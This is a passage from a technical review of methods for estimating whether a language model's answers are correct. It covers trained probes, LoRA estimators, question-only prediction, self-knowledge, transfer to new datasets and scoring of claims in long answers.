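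The main reason is how much each estimator has to learn. A combination's inputs are already confidence scores, so it only has to learn how to weight them. A weighted average of 19 scores has 19 weights, a linear probe may have about 4,000, and LoRA adjusts millions of numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model. Simpler combinations also needed fewer answers. The weighted average usually levelled off by 100 to 200 answers and logistic regression by 200 to 300, while the tree-based methods needed 300 to 500. The random forest sometimes ended up highest. On one set of mathematics problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.90 for both Gemini models, while the weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86.

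The numbers also measure different things. Kapoor's 1,000 examples are enough to beat the simpler baselines on a dataset that wasn't used for training. A combination stops improving at 100 to 200 examples on the dataset it was trained on, which is an easier task. The smallest training set in the combination study was 100 examples for most of its short-answer datasets, so fewer might have worked.

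The number of graded answers can also be a misleading guide to how much an estimator can learn, because it learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 40% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94% right, so 100 graded answers from each would include about 60 errors for GPT-4o and about six for Gemini. An estimator can't learn much about how a model goes wrong from six errors. As models improve, developers may need to grade more answers or pick harder questions to collect the same number of errors.

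A combination of agreement scores needs few graded answers because the ten extra samples provide most of the information, but the model has to generate those samples for every new answer. A LoRA estimator needs more graded answers up front, then only one generated answer per question. For a system that answers millions of questions, the saved computation could easily be worth grading a few hundred more answers.

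### Whether people use the scores

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether better confidence scores change what people do. They recruited 181 people online, about 20 for each version of the study, and had each person answer 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions. In most versions, participants saw an answer from Mistral 7B. In some, they also saw a confidence score from the untrained P(True) prompt, a trained estimator, or a random number generator.

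People agreed with the model more often when the trained scores showed high confidence. The untrained scores were bunched together and gave people little information, and people largely ignored the random scores. Average accuracy was about the same in all these versions, and the scores mainly helped the participants who did worst. Kapoor and colleagues call the results preliminary because each version had so few participants.

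The team first used GPT-3.5 answers from an earlier study, which had been selected to be mostly right in every subject except mathematics. Participants accepted nearly all of them, so a confidence score could have little effect on their decisions. Mistral 7B was wrong often enough to make it difficult to decide whether to accept an answer.

One participant said they became very sceptical of answers scored below 50%, and another said they generally accepted answers above 45%. Accepting an answer with a 45% chance of being right can be sensible on a four-option question, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. But the score has to be calibrated. If answers scored 45% were right only 20% of the time, guessing would be better.

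People in the experiment also found out after every question whether they were right, so they could quickly learn whether to trust the scores. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, so they might keep relying on a meaningless score.

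## What a trained estimator learns

A good AUROC doesn't show what an estimator has learned from its graded answers. Suppose a model answers that the composer Edvard Grieg was born in 1834, when he was born in 1843. An estimator might give this answer a low score because models often get birth years wrong, so the question is difficult. The score might instead be low because the estimator's own language model associates Grieg with 1843, so the answer doesn't fit the question. Or the estimator might detect a difference in the answering model's activations between recalling a year and guessing one. That difference would be private information, which nobody could get from the text.

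These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the estimator can't see the answer, or when it reads a different model's activations.

| What the estimator uses | Works without the answer? | Works with another model's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Yes | Yes |
| Fit between question and answer | No | Yes, if the other model knows the subject |
| Private information | Yes, if it is present before the model answers | No |

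### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. A model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know", which teaches the estimator to predict two thirds. The team added an output to the model, read it at the question's last token, and fine-tuned the entire model. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version distinguished those it got right more than half the time from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864.

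P(IK) measures the chance of success, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. If a question asks for any composite number up to 100, random guesses in that range will be right about three quarters of the time. P(IK) also gives every answer to a question the same score.

P(IK) depends on more than the topic. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Any competent reader could see that the article contains the answer, though, so the increase isn't evidence of private information.

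Later question-only probes are simpler. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) averaged a model's activations separately over questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. On trivia, the scores had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 across six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" usually scored even lower than those it answered incorrectly.

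An estimator can achieve much of this without access to the answering model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted the errors of Llama 3 8B with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. Their classifier did this using only question embeddings from sBERT, a text encoder whose 22.7 million parameters are too few to store many facts. Some of the patterns it could use are trivial, such as that a model can get yes-or-no questions right by luck or may be stronger in some subjects than others. It could also use patterns created by incomplete answer keys. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error.

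Human difficulty ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring how difficult a problem is for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes on activations from before the model began its answer predicted the human ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the correlation for the model's own success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with correlations of up to 0.88 for human ratings and 0.58 for ratings derived from language models' attempts at a different set of problems. Part of the gap may come from noisy labels, since Lugoloobi's team estimated the success rate of the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, from just five attempts per problem.

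Reasoning makes question-only prediction harder. GPT-OSS-20B solved 86.6% of mathematics problems at low reasoning effort and 92.0% at high effort, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. But both probes have to predict the result before the model has done the reasoning.

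### Training on the wrong answers

Kapoor and colleagues ran a control to test whether their LoRA estimator used the answer at all. They replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one but kept the label for the model's original answer. A question about the capital of France might then appear with the answer "Rome" and the label "correct". An estimator trained on this data can learn which questions the model tends to get right, but not how to recognize a correct answer.

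This estimator did much worse than one trained on the real answers, but about as well as the probe on frozen activations. So difficulty alone is enough to train a useful estimator.

The control doesn't show how much of the normal estimator's performance comes from question difficulty, because an estimator that checks answers will also tend to give low scores on hard questions, where more of the answers are wrong. The similar AUROCs also don't prove that the frozen probe ignores the answer.

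The control also can't separate questions that are hard for every model from subjects where this model is weak. Kapoor and colleagues compare the estimator to someone whose friend dabbles in many languages. That person can predict the friend's next mistake from a record of past mistakes in each language, without speaking any of them. Anyone could keep such a record, and an estimator can likewise learn one model's weaknesses from grades on its answers, without any private information. The benefit of real answers isn't evidence of private information either, because any model that knows the subject can check them.

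In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether responses to MMLU questions were correct, given the question alone, the question with the chosen option, or the question with the full response. The judgments became more accurate with each addition. They attribute the last gain to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". However, the responses averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning, so the estimator may also have detected mistakes in that reasoning.

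### Whether a model is its own best judge

Kapoor and colleagues found that an estimator built on Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC on Llama 2 7B's answers than one built on Llama 2 7B itself. This suggests that private information doesn't matter much, because otherwise Llama 2 7B should have been better at judging its own answers. General-purpose text embeddings also rivalled the probe on frozen activations, though LoRA beat both.

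The tool models used by Liu and colleagues gave mixed results. On trivia answers from Llama 2 7B, an estimator that read Gemma 7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 for one that read Llama's own. On answers from Llama 3 8B, Gemma's activations did worse, at 0.843 compared with 0.874. Across nine combinations of model and free-text task, the tool model's activations did better in four and averaged 0.815, compared with 0.819 for the answering model's own. Using a tool model lowered AUROC more on multiple-choice MMLU, from 0.833 to 0.765 for Gemma's answers and from 0.830 to 0.766 for Llama 3's.

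These comparisons mix two effects, because a tool model might win by having more knowledge of the subject, even if the answering model has some private information. A better test builds an estimator from each of two models and trains both on the grades of one model's answers, then on the grades of the other's. If one model is better at estimating correctness in general, it should win on both sets of grades, whereas private information should help each model on its own grades.

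Kadavath and colleagues did this for P(IK) with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training data. The table gives AUROCs on trivia.

| | Predicting model A's success | Predicting model B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator built on A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Estimator built on B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Model B predicted its own success better than A did, by 0.026, but A had no such advantage on its own questions. The same team found that each model's P(IK) was about six points higher on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right. This is weaker evidence, because each estimator had trained on its own model's grades and could have learned from them which subjects that model was good at.

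Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. When the responses were visible, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When the responses were hidden, the two models predicted either one's success about equally well. The researchers conclude that models have little or no private information about whether their own answers are correct.

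The hidden-response test may not be sensitive enough to support that conclusion, though. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, but it answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. If an estimator is hardly more accurate than a constant guess, its accuracy won't reveal a small advantage from private information.

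Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used AUROC and a more sensitive design. They trained question-only probes for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using either each model's own activations or another model's. On complete sets of factual questions, Gemma 2 9B was the only model whose own activations had a clear advantage over another model's, of about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's activations also usually gave the best outside predictions for the other two models.

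Agreement between models may have hidden private information. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts Gemma's success will mostly predict Llama's as well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the same probes did better on all three factual datasets when they used a model's own activations rather than the other model's. This advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. There was no advantage on mathematics, perhaps because the structure of a problem makes it hard for all models alike.

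The advantage is small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when the larger Qwen3-32B is added to the comparison. The paper's headline figure of about 5% is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five points of AUROC. Its figures also imply that the probes on a model's own activations scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, which is close to guessing. The selection of questions also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any information in its activations about its own success is misleading on exactly these questions. The result is still evidence that activations contain information specific to each model, but that information would add very little on ordinary questions.

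Studies are just as divided on whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict each other's behaviour just as well as their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both were given the model's measured history. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.19 for the model itself.

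### Closed models and new topics

If private information adds little, developers who train an open model to judge a closed model's answers lose little by not having the closed model's activations.

Developers can also train an estimator on graded answers from other models. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B estimator on graded MMLU answers from eight models. Its average AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate estimators, each trained on one model's answers. It also scored higher on Qwen3-8B's answers than an estimator trained only on those answers (0.867 against 0.835). It reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, compared with 0.853 for an estimator trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. The shared estimator was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each separate one, so the gain may come from the amount of data as well as its variety. Either way,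 a developer can start with graded answers from open models before collecting any from the closed one.

On specialist questions far beyond the open model's knowledge, the estimator has to rely on difficulty and wording. It may still detect that a subject is hard, but it will be worse at telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

How well an estimator should work on a new topic also depends on what it has learned. Learning which subjects a model gets wrong is little help on a subject missing from the training data. An estimator that checks the answer should still work if its own language model has accurate information about the new subject. Signs that a model is recalling a fact or processing a familiar name should also be useful across factual topics.

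Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested part of this by training on trivia and evaluating on narrower subjects. They compared their activation direction with a classifier that read a text embedding of the question. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over six models.

| Test questions | Text embedding | Activation direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
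| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text embedding was slightly better on familiar questions but clearly worse on new factual ones. Neither method worked well on school mathematics. The team concludes that activations contain a signal of the model's own competence. That conclusion is too strong, because they didn't test a second language model's activations. Any large model may represent how famous a person or city is, and fame would predict success for most models.

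Seo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained and tested on different subjects from ParaRel, a set of factual questions. Compared with the original split, the AUROC of the sBERT classifier fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and that of a probe on Llama 3 8B's activations fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The AUROC of a much simpler score rose from 0.692 to 0.731. To compute this score, they told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token, fitting only a cutoff and the number of probabilities to average. Combining it with the probe gave an AUROC of 0.761 on the new subjects, better than either alone.

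## Estimators used on questions unlike their training data

Developers rarely have graded answers to exactly the questions that users will ask. For example, they may have graded answers to trivia questions but want to score answers about medicine. The argument for training relies on new answers coming from the same distribution as the graded ones, so it gives no guarantee in such cases. Researchers disagree about how much distribution shift a trained estimator can tolerate, partly because they have tested different amounts of it.

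### Degrees of shift

Papers use the phrase "out of distribution" for at least four kinds of change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New subject | Train on science exam questions, use on law exam questions |
| New format | Train on multiple-choice questions, use on the same kind of question without options |
| New dataset for the same task | Train on one collection of mathematics problems, use on another |
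| New task | Train on summaries of news articles, use on trivia |

Changes lower in the table tend to be larger, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Liu and colleagues treat TriviaQA, which tests recall, and CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage, as two datasets for one task. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) treats recall and reading comprehension as separate tasks. Similar experiments could therefore count as transfer within a task in one paper and between tasks in another.

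Stacey and colleagues reviewed 13 papers that tested probes or similar estimators on shifted data, and no two used the same combination of datasets. In seven of the 13, the trained method beat every baseline in the paper on average. Only three of those seven included a token-probability baseline, compared with four of the other six. Some of the trained methods may have won because the baselines were weak, though 13 papers are too few to prove it.

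### Evidence that estimators transfer

Kapoor and colleagues trained on datasets other than MMLU, so their main test, on MMLU, already used questions somewhat unlike the training data. Their training mixture had far more science and humanities than MMLU and almost no social science. The LoRA version of P(True) still did about equally well in all of MMLU's broad subject areas.

In a separate test of question format, estimators were trained on one version of MMLU, with or without answer options, and tested on the other. Transfer from multiple choice to free text was harder than the reverse, but it is more useful because a program can grade the multiple-choice answers used for training. The LoRA estimator did almost as well across formats as within one. After training on multiple choice, it scored free-text answers better than a frozen probe trained on free text. The frozen probe did not transfer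 well from multiple choice to free text.

Another test used SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer. The LoRA estimator gave the unanswerable questions lower confidence than the untrained P(True) prompt did, and stayed calibrated on the answerable ones.

The largest shift in that study was to programming. The training data contained no code, and the test was 62 easy programming problems, with test cases to check each solution. The table compares the untrained P(True) prompt with the LoRA estimator.

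| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Training improved the ranking for all three models, though the AUROCs for Llama are based on only two correct programs. Calibration got slightly worse for two of the three. Llama solved 3% of the problems, so underconfidence could account for at most three points of its 46-point ECE, and nearly all the rest must be overconfidence.

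A change in difficulty is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose right answers look the same to the estimator on old and new questions, and so do wrong answers, but the share of right answers drops from 80% to 40%. The estimator's odds that an answer is right are then too high by a factor of

(0.8/0.2) / (0.4/0.6) = 6.

When an estimator overstates the odds that an answer is correct by a factor of 6, an answer it scores 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) should score 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1). Dividing all the odds by 6 keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC can stay high on new questions even when calibration is poor. This correction subtracts a constant from every logit, which Platt scaling can learn from graded answers to the new questions but temperature scaling can't. A score with one fitted parameter can also lose its calibration on new questions, as the fitted temperature did in the BaseCal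 tests.

Liu and colleagues trained their random forests on either TriviaQA or CoQA and tested them on the other. The table gives AUROCs for the forest that uses activations, next to the best AUROC from an untrained method on each test.

| Test questions | Model | Best untrained score | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma 7B | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.861 |
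| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| CoQA | Gemma 7B | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| CoQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.603 | 0.807 | 0.764 |
| CoQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.725 |

The average loss from the shift was 0.028, which is slight, as the paper says. But for Gemma and Llama 3, the forest's average lead over the best untrained score was also slight to begin with, and it shrank from 0.033 to 0.006. For Llama 2 7B, the lead stayed above 0.1. If the Llama 2 7B estimator's advantage came partly from recognizing wordy answers, we would expect it to survive the shift, because the same word-overlap grader marked both datasets.

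The comparison somewhat disadvantages the forest because the best untrained score was chosen after the results were known. Activations also remained useful in a narrower sense, since the forest that used them did at least as well after the shift as the one without them in all six rows.

Testing on new subjects within the same exam made less difference. Liu and colleagues split the multiple-choice exam MMLU into groups of 40 and 17 subjects, trained the random forest on one group and tested it on the other. Its AUROC fell by 0.012 on average but was still 0.038 higher than that of the best untrained score.

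Combinations of existing scores have transferred best. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on a related one, such as another set of mathematics problems or factual questions. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the test's own dataset, and in 13 tests it was no lower. Two of the three losses were on dataset–model pairs where training on the test's own dataset hadn't helped either.

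This seems plausible given the combinations' inputs. Agreement among repeated answers suggests that an answer is correct on both sets of mathematics problems, so a weight learned on one set should suit the other. An individual activation has no such fixed meaning. However, the study reports only AUROC for these transfers, and the good calibration it found on matching data might not hold when the difficulty changes. It also didn't test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions.

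### Evidence that they don't

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on single datasets and tested them on others. Stacey and colleagues, who include Orgad, report that the probes rarely beat untrained scores outside their training data. Ha and Vo report that, in the same work, probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, and that transfer sometimes worked in only one direction.

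Ha and Vo found a similar result. They trained random forests on activations from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using three sets of short-answer questions: TriviaQA, the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, and the common-sense puzzles of Winogrande. Averaged over both models, AUROC was 0.81 when training and test questions came from the same dataset, 0.73 for transfer between trivia and reading comprehension, and 0.59 for transfer to or from the common-sense puzzles. In a plot of the activations, the trivia and reading questions were also closer to each other than to the puzzles.

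These experiments differ in too many ways to show how performance changes as test questions become less like the training data. Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a set of training and test data, to measure this directly. They used it to train more than 2,000 probes on two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In the main comparison, they trained every probe on 1,800 graded answers and varied only the source of those answers.

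The short-answer tests were SciQ (school science), TriviaQA and CoQA, whose answers average about two words. The table shows PRR averaged over the three tests, with AlignScore as the grader. The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network whose input here is middle-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Source of the 1,800 graded answers | PRR, Llama 3.1 8B | PRR, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
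| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Nine other datasets, 200 answers each, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Three summarization datasets | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One summarization dataset | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On Llama, the probe beat sequence probability by 0.06 with matching training data and lost by at least 0.11 in every other setting. On Gemma, it lost even with matching data. A PRR of 0.26 is still better than discarding answers at random, so the probe had learned something that transferred. But multiplying the token probabilities, which requires no graded answers, would have given more than twice that PRR.

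Sequence probability scores 0.57 in every setting because the test questions are the same and the method uses no training data. Its performance does vary with the type of question. On Llama, its PRR was 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on CoQA, and it is no better than chance on ProbeDrift's longer answers. Perplexity did as well on those two datasets but scored only 0.20 on SciQ, where sequence probability scored 0.58. The best agreement scores were level with sequence probability on Llama and slightly lower on Gemma.

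Surprisingly, training on a single other question-answering dataset, MedQuAD, gave worse results than training on summaries. MedQuAD contains medical questions with passage-length answers, which have little in common with two-word answers about school science. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes of task with changes in subject, length and difficulty. The label "same task" can therefore be a poor guide to whether an estimator will transfer.

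More elaborate probes did no better. Uhead, a small transformer that reads attention patterns and token probabilities, equalled the simple probe on Llama when trained on matching data, with a PRR of 0.63. When trained on nine other datasets, it fell to 0.17. A larger version scored −0.36, far worse than random, after training on one summarization dataset. Only one trained method beat sequence probability in any of the four shifted settings on either model, scoring 0.59 against 0.57 on Llama. It used sequence probability in its own calculation, and its score dropped to −0.14 after training on MedQuAD.

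Several checks suggest the decline isn't an accident of the setup. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the training with five random seeds, on two of the short-answer sets and one with longer answers. The probe's average PRR was 0.58 when trained on matching data, 0.31 when trained on nine other datasets and 0.22 when trained on summaries. The single run behind the main results gave 0.59, 0.36 and 0.30, so those results may slightly overstate the probe's performance. Using four times as many graded answers raised the PRR in these settings by only 0.02 to 0.04. Grading by exact match made the contrast larger, with a PRR of 0.48 for the Llama probe trained on nine other datasets and 0.69 for sequence probability.

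### Why a probe stops working

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked when trained and tested within each dataset, so a lack of information about correctness in the model's activations can't generally explain why probes fail on new questions. Instead, the relation between activations and correctness changes between datasets.

To make this visible, they used partial least squares to reduce the activations to the two directions most useful for predicting grades. They fitted the directions on one set of answers and measured the rank correlation between predictions and grades on another. On SciQ, the correlation was 0.52 when both sets came from SciQ, 0.46 when the fit used nine other datasets, and 0.25 when it used only summaries. The corresponding correlations on TriviaQA were 0.54, 0.26 and 0.27.

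A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let *w* be the direction in the activations that best predicts correctness on the training questions, and *w*′ the best direction on the new questions. If the activations vary equally in every direction, a linear probe that uses *w* where it should use *w*′ has

correlation with grades = cos θ × (best possible correlation),

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees the probe keeps half of its correlation, roughly the loss on SciQ after training on summaries. At 90 degrees it is useless. Beyond 90 degrees it ranks wrong answers above right ones, which is one way to get a negative PRR. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the formula is only an illustration.

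A probe trained on summaries might learn, for example, to detect whether a sentence matches the article in the prompt. A trivia question comes with no article, so the probe's score may have little to do with whether the answer is true.

### Choices that matter only after a shift

Some design choices hardly affect a probe on familiar questions but affect it a great deal on unfamiliar ones. Stacey and colleagues compared several designs on six models, again using two sets of short answers and one of longer ones. The table shows average PRR.

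| Activations the probe reads | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on nine others | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The choice of layer makes a difference of 0.04 on matching data and 0.15 after training on summaries, while averaging makes a difference of 0.02 and 0.12. A developer who tests only on held-out questions from the training dataset would therefore have little reason to prefer one design. Liu and colleagues, for instance, saw only small differences between these options on matching data. Qwen2.5-3B did better with a somewhat later layer than the middle one, so the middle layer isn't always best.

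This may explain part of the disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues, whose frozen probe read the last layer and failed to transfer from multiple choice to free text. A middle-layer probe might have narrowed the gap with LoRA, but neither team tested one. Their transfer tests also used the untrained P(True) prompt as the baseline rather than sequence probability. But token probabilities might not have been a stronger baseline on free-text MMLU, where perplexity predicted correctness poorly.

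Adding or removing layers barely changed the probe's results on new datasets. Linear probes fitted by gradient descent transferred about as well as larger ones, but those fitted by solving the regression equations directly did worse.

The grades used for training also affect transfer. On SciQ and TriviaQA, Stacey and colleagues replaced AlignScore with grades from GPT-5, which could award partial credit. The table gives the PRR of the Llama probe for each combination of training and test grades.

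| Training grades | Test grades | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on nine others | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The second row gives the clearest evidence that better training grades help. Training on GPT-5's grades slightly lowered PRR on the test dataset's own questions but raised it on new ones, even when AlignScore graded the test. The last row looks much better, but the probe may also have learned how GPT-5 tends to grade, which would raise its test results without making it better at recognizing true answers.

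### Remedies

One response is to train on more varied questions. In ProbeDrift, training on nine other datasets worked much better than training on MedQuAD alone, but the nine included short-answer sets similar to the test questions. Variety helped less when the training data was not similar to the test questions. Training on three summarization datasets gave a PRR of 0.35 on Llama, compared with 0.32 for one, though the gap was wider on Gemma. Ha and Vo found no benefit from adding the common-sense puzzles to SQuAD before testing on TriviaQA. AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.659 for Llama and from 0.718 to 0.707 for Mistral. They also cite a different Liu and colleagues (2024), who got decent transfer by training on many datasets across tasks and domains, as Kapoor and colleagues did with 16.

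LoRA and a larger training set aren't enough by themselves. Stacey and colleagues tested an estimator from Obeso and colleagues (2025) that combines LoRA with a linear probe and was trained on 10,000 examples. Its average PRR on Llama's short answers was 0.38, compared with 0.57 for sequence probability, even though its training data included TriviaQA. The test was not entirely fair, because Obeso and colleagues built the estimator to flag individual names and facts within long texts.

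Another approach is to have the model check a claim before a probe is applied to its activations. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason about whether a statement was true and to give its confidence. They then trained a probe on the activations from that reasoning, using the stated confidence instead of human grades as labels. The probe's accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points on average when it was moved between six collections of statements, on topics from animals to biomedicine. However, the transferred probes were no more accurate than asking the model directly whether each statement was true, which also averaged about 69%.

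Adding token-probability features to the activations has more support. For short-answer questions, Ha and Vo added the average and maximum of both the negative log probability and the token entropy. Accuracy and AUROC improved in all 18 transfers, including those with two training datasets. Average AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.79 in transfers between trivia and reading comprehension, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 in transfers to or from the common-sense puzzles. For multiple-choice questions, they added the options' probabilities and the entropy of those probabilities, and accuracy improved in 15 of 18 transfers.

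Ha and Vo didn't report how well the four features would have done without the activations, so the improved forest may be no better than an untrained score. Their analysis of the forests supports this suspicion, since in most cases the probability features contributed more to the predictions than any activation did. The added features usually helped more when the forests kept only the 300 activations most correlated with the grades, presumably because thousands of other activations no longer diluted them.

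ProbeDrift compares sequence probability with a trained estimator that takes it as an input and measures how unusual the activations are. On Llama, the estimator's PRR was 0.60 on data like its training data but between 0.05 and 0.30 after a shift, while sequence probability alone stayed at 0.57. Including a good score among the inputs protects an estimator only if its learned weights still suit the new questions.

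Stacey and colleagues therefore propose setting the weights by a fixed rule, which they call hybrid back-off. The rule relies on the probe for familiar inputs and on sequence probability for unfamiliar ones. It starts by measuring how far a new answer's activations lie from those of the training answers, using Mahalanobis distance, which allows for some activations varying more than others and for correlations between them. Let *R* be the rank of that distance among the distances of the training answers, scaled to run from 0 for the most typical to 1 for the most unusual. The weight on sequence probability is

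*W* = *R* + 0.5 if *R* ≤ 0.5, and *W* = 1 otherwise,

and the combined uncertainty is

*U* = (1 − *W*) · *U*(probe) + *W* · *U*(sequence probability).

The most typical answers get an even mixture of the two. The probe has no influence once an answer is more unusual than half of the training answers.

| Training data | Llama: probe | Llama: sequence probability | Llama: back-off | Gemma: probe | Gemma: sequence probability | Gemma: back-off |
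|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The other three settings | 0.26–0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.11–0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On matching data, back-off beat both of its components on both models. With nine other datasets, it was 0.04 better than sequence probability on Llama and 0.03 worse on Gemma. In the remaining settings, its results equal those of sequence probability because it had effectively stopped using the probe. Back-off therefore limits the damage when a probe doesn't transfer, but it doesn't make the probe transfer. It also requires sequence probability to work on the new questions, which restricts it to short answers.

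The rule is also harder to apply in a chatbot than in an experiment. The two uncertainties are on different scales, so Stacey and colleagues replace each one with its rank among all the test answers before combining them. A chatbot has to score each answer as it arrives, without the full set to rank it against. A developer could rank each new answer against a stored sample of earlier ones, but the ranks would drift if users began asking about something else. A rank also isn't a probability of being right, and converting it into one would require graded answers to the new questions.

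## Answers of several sentences or more

Most of the "open-ended" answers in these experiments are only a few words long. In the ProbeDrift tests by Stacey and colleagues, answers average 1.5 words on SciQ, 2.3 on TriviaQA and 2.5 on CoQA. Answers in the three "long" datasets average 21, 37 and 54 words. A chatbot asked for a biography or medical advice may write several hundred words, and an answer of that length is often partly right and partly wrong.

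### Scoring claims instead of answers

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, and died in 1944." Only the last date is wrong; she died in 1934. The text makes five claims, and an estimator might score them as follows.

| Claim | Grade | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 1 | 0.95 |
| Curie was born in 1867 | 1 | 0.90 |
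| Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1911 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Curie died in 1944 | 0 | 0.40 |

A single score for this answer could mean at least two things. The expected share of correct claims is the average of the five confidences, 0.82. The probability that every claim is correct is their product, 0.29, if errors are independent. Either kind of score could be perfectly calibrated, because the two predict different grades. The gap between them grows with length. With 40 claims at 95% each, the expected share is still 95%, but the chance of a flawless answer is 13%. Readers can see from the claim scores, but not from either overall score, that they should check the year of death.

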